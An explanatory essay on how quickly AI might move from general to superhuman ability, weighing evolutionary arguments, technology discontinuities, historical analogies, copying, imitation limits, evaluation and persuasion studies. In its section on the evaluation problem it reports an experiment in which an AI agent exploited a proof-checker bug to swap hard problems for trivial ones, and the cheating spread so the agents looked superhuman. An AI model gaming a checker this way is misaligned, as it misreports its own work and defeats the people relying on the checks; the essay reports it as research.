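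Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. Humans may have appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them, partly because oxygen had to build up. An event that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, if the other lineages died out without a trace. The first lineage to succeed may also have prevented later ones from succeeding. All eight lists of hard steps that they compared include human intelligence, but they point out that other animals use tools, solve problems and learn from one another. They do not claim to have disproved the model.

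Watson defends a revised version that includes 1.5 billion years of delays while the environment changed, which lowers the best estimate from four hard steps to two or three. Astronomers may be able to test the two accounts. If photosynthesis has filled the atmospheres of many other planets with oxygen, it was not a hard step.

This dispute matters little to someone who accepts SIA, because on that rule our existence already shows that human-level intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. Someone who relies on SSA has only moderate support for that conclusion, from animals such as octopuses and from the timing of evolution. Both rules concern how hard it was to produce observers like us, so neither can be used to estimate how hard it would be to go beyond human-level intelligence.

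### Why evolution stopped at the human level

The level of intelligence humans have reached is weak evidence of a limit on intelligence itself, because evolution worked under constraints that machines do not have. A larger brain needs more energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Evolution has also had only a few hundred thousand generations since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 20 megawatts uses a million times as much power. Engineers can also copy a trained system, whereas a human takes twenty years to grow up.

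The limits set by birth and energy may not fully explain why human brains stopped growing. Yudkowsky notes that some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. If brains could have grown further, something else may have stopped them. Greater intelligence may no longer have led to more surviving children, which would not matter for machines. Or extra brain tissue may no longer have added much intelligence, which would suggest diminishing returns just where the step from general AI to superintelligence begins. We cannot tell from fossils which explanation is right, because evolution has left no example of a mind above the human level.

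## Comparisons with other technologies

Engineers have often built machines that outdo nature at one thing, so some forecasters use the history of technology to predict what will happen when AI surpasses humans. In this method, called reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks comparable past cases (the reference class) and bases a first estimate on how they turned out, before considering the details of the new case.

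Suppose a city's engineers expect to build a tram line in four years. If twenty similar lines took 50 percent longer than planned on average, six years is a better first guess, even if nobody can say what will go wrong. Estimating from similar past cases works well here because there are many tram lines and they resemble one another. Superintelligence has no obvious set of similar cases. It would be a piece of software and a general-purpose technology like electricity, but some people compare it to a new weapon or a new species, and each comparison suggests a different answer about how hard it would be to reach.

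### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) used a very broad class, technological progress in general. It looked for discontinuities, single advances worth many years of earlier progress. The researchers gathered suggestions of inventions that might have been sudden, found historical data on each, and decided whether earlier progress had been linear or exponential. Then they converted each advance into years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was improving by 2 units a year, and a new version now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

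Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had one of at least a century. Some of these trends were so patchy that nobody could say what the next value should have been. Jumps of a century or more that clearly broke with the earlier trend appeared in 12 of the 38, and ten events caused them:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
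| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
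| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, a trend had a clear jump of this size about once in a thousand years. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". In an earlier review of the arguments about AGI, AI Impacts called the base rate extremely low, but it had then verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress.

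The collection is not a fair sample, because the researchers were looking for sudden jumps. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that they followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and that the set probably leans heavily towards large discontinuities. The share they found, 12 of 38 trends (32 percent), is therefore a rough upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies, 12 of which appeared to have big jumps. It assumes that a closer look would confirm a third of those, which leaves 4 of 50, or 8 percent. It suggests that even this is probably too high.

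Many of the jumps came in qualities that few people were trying to maximise. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The German army seems to have built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Companies spend heavily to make AI more capable, so its progress should be smoother than the growth in the size of ships. The two AI trends in the study fit this expectation, since neither chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 nor image recognition up to AlexNet had a jump of ten years.

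Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If the pattern holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

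Even if jumps are rare, the step from general AI to superintelligence could be short. AI Impacts measures a jump against the earlier pace of progress, and AI is already progressing very fast. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it would double 30 times in ten years, going from one hour to about a billion hours. AI could go far beyond the human level within a few years without any single advance large enough for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

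### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano expects few jumps in valuable technologies because when many people want a machine, they build and use whatever version they can get to work, so a slightly worse version usually comes before a good one. If the same holds for AI, the first superintelligence would replace systems that were almost as capable.

AI Impacts uses the same reasoning against the idea that a company could cause a sudden jump in the world's intelligence by running a huge number of copies of a new general AI. A company can also copy a better audio player to every computer, but nobody notices a jump because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, if extra computing power brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they reached the human level. Christiano's argument implies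 small steps, which could still follow one another quickly.

The argument is weaker where a machine is useless below some threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909, but it could not have crossed the Atlantic because early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Engineers improved both speed and range, and when a converted bomber made the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Slightly worse aeroplanes already existed, but none of them could compete for the record for the fastest crossing. Anyone watching aeroplanes improve could still have foreseen the jump, and Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. AI could jump in the same way at a particular job when it acquires the last skill the job requires.

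Steven Byrnes, who expects a simple learning algorithm to produce superintelligence, accepts in *Foom & Doom 1* that extremely profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He answers with examples of simple inventions that did come late: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases and baseball bats are weak comparisons because they attracted far less money and talent than companies now put into AI.

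Byrnes replies that money does not guarantee a quick discovery, since a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis when he wrote. The 2026 proof is far too long to be a simple idea that everyone had missed, although mathematicians may still find a shorter one.

### Past trends or a causal model

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how to forecast the effects of advanced AI. Hanson relied on past patterns of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about another 60-fold. If AI brought a third change of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

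Yudkowsky thought this pattern left out the most important change. In every period, human brains did the inventing, and no invention improved the design of the brain, so data from those periods cannot show what happens once the inventor improves too. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 description of the new situation, in which people give an AI the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Yudkowsky preferred to reason from this change rather than from the earlier pattern, and he expected the gains to compound much faster than in any earlier period.

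Hanson distrusted causal models of things nobody has observed, because there is no way to check them. He wanted forecasters to use ideas that had already worked on other cases. AI Impacts raises a similar objection to Yudkowsky's model, arguing that feedback loops are common but very few become fast and strong enough to dominate everything else. Nathan Lambert, writing about the models of early 2026, likewise believes that AI is improving itself but that this will not lead to a fast takeoff.

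Both methods had a serious weakness. Hanson's reference class contained only two transitions, too few to show how much the size of such changes varies. Yudkowsky had no measurements of how much one improvement in AI helps with the next. The two also disagreed less about speed than the debate suggests, since the economy Hanson predicted, doubling every few weeks, would grow far faster than any in history. They disagreed more about whether one AI project could pull ahead of everyone else, which Hanson doubted because he expected projects to trade with and copy one another.

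Flight, nuclear weapons, whales and electricity each suggest a different course for the step from general AI to superintelligence. Forecasters can choose a reference class by asking what caused each course and whether that cause also applies to AI. For example, someone who thinks nuclear weapons were a sudden advance because of a threshold should compare AI with them only if AI also has a threshold.

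### Powered flight

The speed of birds was not a barrier for aeroplanes. Swifts reach about 70 mph in level flight, and aeroplanes passed 100 mph in 1912, nine years after the Wright brothers' first flight. AI Impacts found that the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put it 19 years ahead of the trend. The record then rose by an average of 129 mph a year. The 1956 record was the only jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976, and it was unrelated to the speed of birds, which aeroplanes had overtaken more than four decades earlier.

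Later, aircraft stopped getting faster. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set a record of 2,193 mph in 1976, and no piloted jet has officially beaten it. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s. At high speeds, drag and heat make each further gain expensive, and few passengers will pay for it. If AI follows the same course, it will pass the human level without slowing down, keep improving for some time, and level off where more capability is no longer worth the cost.

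But speed is only one of a bird's abilities. No aircraft can land on a twig, live on insects and heal its own wing. The history of airspeed records is therefore a better guide to AI progress in a single skill than to progress towards superintelligence, which must surpass humans in nearly all skills.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists four features that may explain the jump:

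- The weapons drew on a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered.
- The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives.
- Scientists realised that such weapons were possible only when it was already worth building them on a huge scale.
- A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb with too little does not work at all.

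In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander compares the step to superintelligence to enlarging a hydrogen bomb once one has been built, which he considers the easy part. The record supports him on the bomb. The first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, released about 10 megatons, some 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Nine years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons. If intelligence works this way, the hard step is reaching general AI, and developers can then reach superintelligence by adding computing power.

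Nobody has built a larger bomb than the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, tested in 1961, because armies had no use for one. Demand for more intelligence might last longer. But AI's progress so far does not look like the development of a weapon that needs a critical mass to work. A half-working nuclear bomb was of no use, whereas companies have sold a long series of AI models, each somewhat better than the last. Developers were also scaling up AI by adding computing power long before anyone called a model general, so easy scaling began before the supposed threshold.

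The size of the nuclear jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per unit of weight by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress. AI Impacts found no clear improvement per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. An AI could similarly outperform every expert but cost more than they do, and would then spread slowly at first.

### Whales

Alexander also compares human intelligence to the size of whales. The difference in weight between two kinds of blue whale is greater than the difference between a bacterium and an elephant. He suggests that size can increase enormously in a short time once an animal has a body that can be scaled up and lives where greater size is useful and possible. Human intelligence may have grown in the same way. If so, a general AI would be the first design that scales well, and superintelligence would follow as soon as developers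 supplied enough hardware.

Alexander says the change from a horse-like land animal to whales took a couple of million years, which is much too short. The land ancestors of whales lived about 50 million years ago, and fully aquatic whales appeared roughly 10 million years later. The largest whales did evolve quickly, but only within about the last five million years, probably after changes in the ocean concentrated their food. Whales had therefore lived in water, which supported their weight, for more than 30 million years before any became as large as a blue whale. The corrected history still fits his idea that a scalable design can grow quickly, but in this case the growth came only after a long wait for the right food supply.

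The comparison also depends on measuring growth as a difference in weight rather than a ratio. An elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as a bacterium, while a blue whale is only about 25 times as heavy as an elephant, so in ratios nearly all of the growth came before whales. Alexander picked the most extreme case he could find. Many animals have moved into new environments without becoming giants, and a fair reference class would include them.

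### Electricity and computing

Electric power spread slowly. *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. The share rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before that, then by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

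The delay came mainly from the factories rather than the motors. Owners had working buildings designed for steam or water power, in which one engine turned long shafts that drove all the machines, and replacing these buildings was not profitable. At first many owners just added electric motors to the old shafts. The large gains came when they built single-storey factories in which each machine had its own motor and stood where the work required it. David and Wright also attribute part of the gains to higher wages and a more stable workforce after mass immigration from Europe ended.

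Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018) reports that computers became widespread in American businesses only in the 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Online shopping took two decades to reach 10 percent of retail sales.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, early adoption, and the slower changes that organisations make around a new technology. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the economic and social effects to take decades. They also reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. But they added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities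 advance rapidly. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though its drawbacks are obvious.

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with a third author, Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they expect the main delay to come from institutions. An AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, but each drug would still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They want to reform such institutions as well as study them, so they do not treat the delays as fixed.

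Electricity is a good comparison for how long society takes to use a technology, but a poor one for how quickly the technology improves. Widespread use can come decades after the technology is capable enough. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the forecast for machines that can do every task better than people is 2047. The forecast for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, is 2116, 69 years later.

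Slow adoption could still delay the step from general AI to superintelligence if AI has to learn from use. Narayanan argued in slides for a World Bank conference that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. The argument is most plausible for skills that need experience of the physical world or of particular workplaces. It applies much less to mathematics, where a model can practise inside a computer.

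### Four tests for an analogy

A comparison is more useful if it measures the same kind of thing, if the inputs grew at a similar rate, if any physical limit that shaped the old technology also applies to the new one, and if both technologies can do the research that improves them. None of the comparisons passes the first test for AI capability. Airspeed, explosive energy and body weight are single quantities, and the share of factories with electric motors measures use. The other three tests separate the comparisons better:

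| Comparison | Similar growth in inputs | Free of a limit that may not apply to AI | Does its own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Fails | Fails: drag and heat | Fails |
| Nuclear weapons | Passes briefly | Passes | Fails |
| Whales | Fails | Fails: food supply | Fails |
| Electricity | Fails | Fails: a share cannot exceed 100 percent | Fails |
| Computing | Passes in part | Fails: a share cannot exceed 100 percent | Passes in part |

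Effective compute, one of the inputs to AI progress, has grown tenfold a year, far faster than is normal for a technology. American electricity output only roughly doubled during the 1920s. The Manhattan Project comes closest because its budget rose so suddenly, but the increase lasted only a few years. Computing power per dollar has sustained fast growth the longest, but at a much slower rate than effective compute.

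Aircraft stopped getting faster because of drag, heat and cost, so their levelling-off is a guide to AI only if intelligence meets a similar obstacle. The earlier part of the comparison, when aircraft overtook birds, is more likely to apply to AI. Nothing about air changes at the speed of a swift, and anyone who expects AI to slow down at the human level needs a reason why that level is different.

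The test Yudkowsky cared about is whether a technology can do the research that improves it. Faster aeroplanes and bigger bombs do not design their successors. Engineers use computers to design better chips, but people still direct the work. AI may go further. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI assistance. METR calls this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic, which commissioned the study, withheld the most useful evidence from publication. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every research task that someone can specify, because hard-to-specify work will remain between those tasks.

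The same test raises a problem for the electricity comparison. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, so owners and engineers took decades to work out the new layout. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues more broadly that when machines replaced muscle power, people turned to brain power, and it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced that too. A superintelligence could plan the reorganisation itself, which would remove one cause of delay, but it would still have to wait for new buildings, changes in the law and the results of clinical trials.

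## Whether general AI would stop near the human level

One reason to expect AI to slow down near the human level is that today's models learned mainly from human work, so they may have trouble going beyond it. But a general AI would be software, so its owners could copy it, speed it up and give it more memory. A machine with only human ability might then achieve far more than any human.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

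In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation in many general fields.
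- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, as people are much cleverer than elephants.

Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. The form still affects how large the step from general AI is, because quality superintelligence needs a better mind, while speed and collective superintelligence might need only more hardware.

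According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have several advantages that grow with computing power. An AI can take in several books in seconds, and its owners can copy it together with everything it has learned. Copies can also share their experience directly, whereas people have to put theirs into words. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, adds that a team of AIs would never have to wait for a busy specialist, because it could clone the specialist.

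Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI copies the world can run grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 10,000 copies would become more than six million in two years. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level copies would amount to superintelligence, even if none of them were a genius. If they are right, the step from general AI to superintelligence requires no improvement in any individual system. They leave open which kinds of work such a group could do.

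### Work that divides among copies

Searching a large program for security flaws is easy to divide among copies of an AI. Each copy can examine a different part of the code with little need to communicate, so twice as many copies finish in about half the time. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them.

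Einstein's work on general relativity would have been much harder to divide. It took him from 1907 to 1915, and each attempt depended on what he had learned from the last. More physicists could have tried more ideas at once, but they could not have started the later steps until someone had finished the earlier ones.

Most large projects combine both kinds of work. Suppose a project would take one expert 100 years, with 95 years of work that can be divided among many workers and five years of steps that must be done in order. A million copies of an AI working at human speed would finish the divisible work in under an hour but still need five years for the rest, so the project would go only 20 times faster. If the copies also think 50 times as fast as a person, the five years shrink to about five weeks. But if six months of those five years are spent waiting for cells to grow, the project takes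 about seven months, and faster thinking cannot bring it below six.

Chess offers a rough test of whether numbers can make up for lower skill. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The crowd played far better than its average member, but Kasparov won. In 2025 about 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in a similar game. In both games, large numbers made up for much of the difference in skill.

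Copies of one AI might gain less from numbers than those crowds did. If 101 independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but if they are copies that all make the same mistakes, it is right only 70 percent of the time. Genewein and colleagues note that human groups benefit from specialists with different skills, and that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel. Developers could train copies to specialise, but nobody yet knows how much this would help.

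### Why imitation might level off

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next word in text that people wrote. The model scores better when it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. If most writers make the same mistake, a model that repeats it will score better than one that corrects it. As training continues, the model's output approaches a perfect imitation of human writing, and beyond that point this kind of training would not improve it further.

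A model that learns by imitation can surpass the average writer, because it can imitate the best authors in every field and combine what they know. It can also avoid errors that only a few people make, as a majority vote among independent advisers would. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes puts the "natural ceiling" of imitation at existing human knowledge. He points out that children raised without a grammatical language have created one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doubts that a language model trained on text without grammar would ever do the same.

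In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) develops the argument by imagining a model that watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The model may learn to copy the program's play, but it cannot reproduce the program's learning, because the program improves by changing its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, while the model's weights stay fixed once its training ends. The only practical way to find out how the program will play after millions more rounds is to run its own learning method, which is no longer imitation.

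On this view, a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but not the years in which someone builds a new field. Byrnes imagines sealing a population of geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks they would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but that language models with fixed weights would not, however much text fit in their context windows, just as no amount of extra text in its context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

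Several readers objected that developers can update a model's weights, for example by training it on what it has recently worked out. Byrnes accepts that such a system might exist. The learning would then come from the updating procedure, so his argument applies only to learning by imitation, not to every system that began with it.

Writing also records the results of thought better than the process. A published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts and the decisions to abandon them. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose that AI's abilities are uneven because some brain functions, such as lifelong learning and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. They argue that current benchmarks hardly measure these functions, and that the large sets of brain data needed to teach them do not exist. If they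 are right, more human text would not fill the gap, but nobody has yet tested their remedy of training AI on brain data.

### The abstraction barrier

Human writing already divides the world into concepts such as force, gene and inflation. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner that models trained on this writing can recombine its concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They call this limit the abstraction barrier.

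They illustrate it by imagining a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a less demanding test in 2025. He asked whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could produce general relativity, and said the answer was clearly no.

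The pre-Newtonian example is an unfair test of the model, because no person of that period could have reached general relativity from books either. Scientists needed more than two centuries, along with telescopes, laboratories and one another's results. A fairer test would let many copies of the model make observations and learn from them for a long time.

Even if the barrier exists, it would limit each copy separately, and Genewein and colleagues think a large group of copies could still outperform human organisations through speed and memory. New concepts about the physical world would need testing, so the speed of experiments might limit this part of the second leap.

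In 2026, AI models proved theorems that no person had been able to prove, which rules out the simplest version of the imitation ceiling. These proofs are weaker evidence about the abstraction barrier, because a proof can combine familiar ideas in a new way. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing space of ideas and creating a new one. They class AI's achievements so far, including the new theorems, mainly as exploration.

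### How systems get past their teachers

DeepMind first trained a neural network for AlphaGo to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games, until it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time. AlphaGo then improved by playing against versions of itself.

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. It knew only the rules and started with random moves. It improved by repeating a loop:

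- Before each move, the program searches ahead. The network's guesses guide the search, which usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
- The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
- Training adjusts the network so that it guesses the moves the search preferred and predicts who will win.
- The improved network then guides the next search.

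After three days of training on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

Language models now surpass the human examples they learned from by a related method. Developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises and programming tasks. The model makes many attempts at each, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model's score on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, with no human solutions to copy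 at that stage. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which often include such practice, have started to use at least as much computing power as text prediction.

This resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero, because the model starts with what it learned from people. The model also needs an occasional success to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only about a 6 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Developers can get round this by starting with easier problems, so that the model can sometimes solve the harder ones by the time it tries them.

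### The evaluation problem

All these methods need a way to tell better work from worse. The rules of Go determine the winner however strong the players are, but most work has no such rules. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and warn that AI progress could stall if nobody solves it.

Suppose lawyers compare pairs of legal arguments written by a model and pick the better one 90 percent of the time. Training on their choices will improve the model. Once its arguments are better than any the lawyers could write, they may pick correctly only 60 percent of the time, then 50 percent, which is no better than chance. If they also slightly prefer longer arguments, they will keep rating the model higher as it trains, but only because its arguments are getting longer.

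People can often judge work they could not do themselves. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. Human graders can therefore train a model somewhat beyond their own level, though how far probably varies by field. For example, a doctor can see within days whether an antibiotic worked, but a government may not know for decades whether a pension reform was wise.

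Automatic checks can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, and the cheating agents' mathematics appeared superhuman by the checker's count. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

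Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to evaluate systems above the human level. Models could set problems for one another or compete, which is how people already rank chess programs that no human can beat. Developers could also judge a system by its contribution to an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, although results would arrive slowly and be hard to interpret. They still consider a practical test of general superhuman ability an unsolved problem.

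### Checkable and open-ended work

If progress beyond the human level depends on checking results reliably, AI should surpass people sooner in mathematics and programming than in strategy or literature. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This result covers only the agents of 2026 and does not establish a permanent limit. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with better models.

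The search for unusual elliptic curves shows how well AI can do when answers are easy to check. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. They can combine known solutions to produce new ones. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions they need to generate all the others. Finding a curve of high rank is very hard, but once someone has a curve and a list of independent solutions, a computer can confirm that the rank is at least the number of solutions on the list.

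Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reported in September 2026 that Claude had taken days to break the record for the rank of an elliptic curve. Its curves had ranks of at least 30 and 31, while the last human advance had taken 18 years, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. By November, AI-assisted searches had reached 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that these searches used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians also want to know whether ranks can grow without limit. That question is still open, and another record curve cannot answer it, because there could still be a limit above the new record.

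The elliptic curves suggest that AI is better at pushing an existing method further than at finding a new one. But they are only one case, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settled a general question that no search for examples could have settled. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts, which is evidence against a sharp divide between checkable and open-ended work.

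The range of work that computers can check can also grow. For most of history, only other mathematicians could check a difficult proof. Computers can now check proofs too, because people built Lean and translated a large body of mathematics into it. Better simulations of, say, chemical reactions or electronic circuits may let computers check work in other fields. It is harder to see how a computer could check whether a novel or a foreign policy is good.

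### How much room there is above the best humans

Better training cannot take an AI far past people at a task where people are already close to the best possible performance. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, because perfect play always leads to a draw.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, compares computers with people on several tasks. Computers beat people at multiplication by an enormous factor. Their lead in chess is smaller, and according to the essay, the best program could not beat the human champion if the program started without its queen. At the time, computers could not match a competent person at large software projects or novels. The essay raises the possibility that complex problems become so much harder at each level that even a very intelligent machine would gain little, but says it was too soon to tell.

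The essay also gives a reason to expect the opposite. A poor programmer may choose a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Small advantages can multiply too. If a project has ten levels of planning and a machine does 20 percent better at each, its overall result is about six times as good (1.2 to the tenth power). Machines might therefore be able to surpass the best humans by more in complex work than in simple work.

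The case for a low limit is stronger for forecasting noisy events. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible because chance affects the outcome.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If p is the true chance of the event and q is the forecast:

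expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. An expert who says 60 percent has an expected score of 0.22, and someone who always says 50 percent has an expected score of 0.25. The expert already has three-quarters of the possible improvement over always saying 50 percent, so even a superintelligence could lower the expert's score by only 0.01.

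The calculation assumes a fixed chance of 70 percent, but the chance depends on what the forecaster knows. If better information shows that the event is 95 percent likely, the best expected score falls to about 0.05. Better information has greatly improved weather forecasts. Britain's Met Office says that its four-day forecast is now as accurate as its one-day forecast was 30 years ago. An AI that read every local newspaper might similarly learn more about an election than any human forecaster, though it could not know of a scandal that had not happened yet.

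### AI against expert persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion seems to leave little room for improvement, because people have firm opinions and skilled speakers have practised it for thousands of years. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader.

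In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

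| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI with a tool that also showed them what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points, nearly as much as their own 5.0-point lead over randomly chosen people. At least in this kind of conversation, the best humans were not close to the best possible performance.

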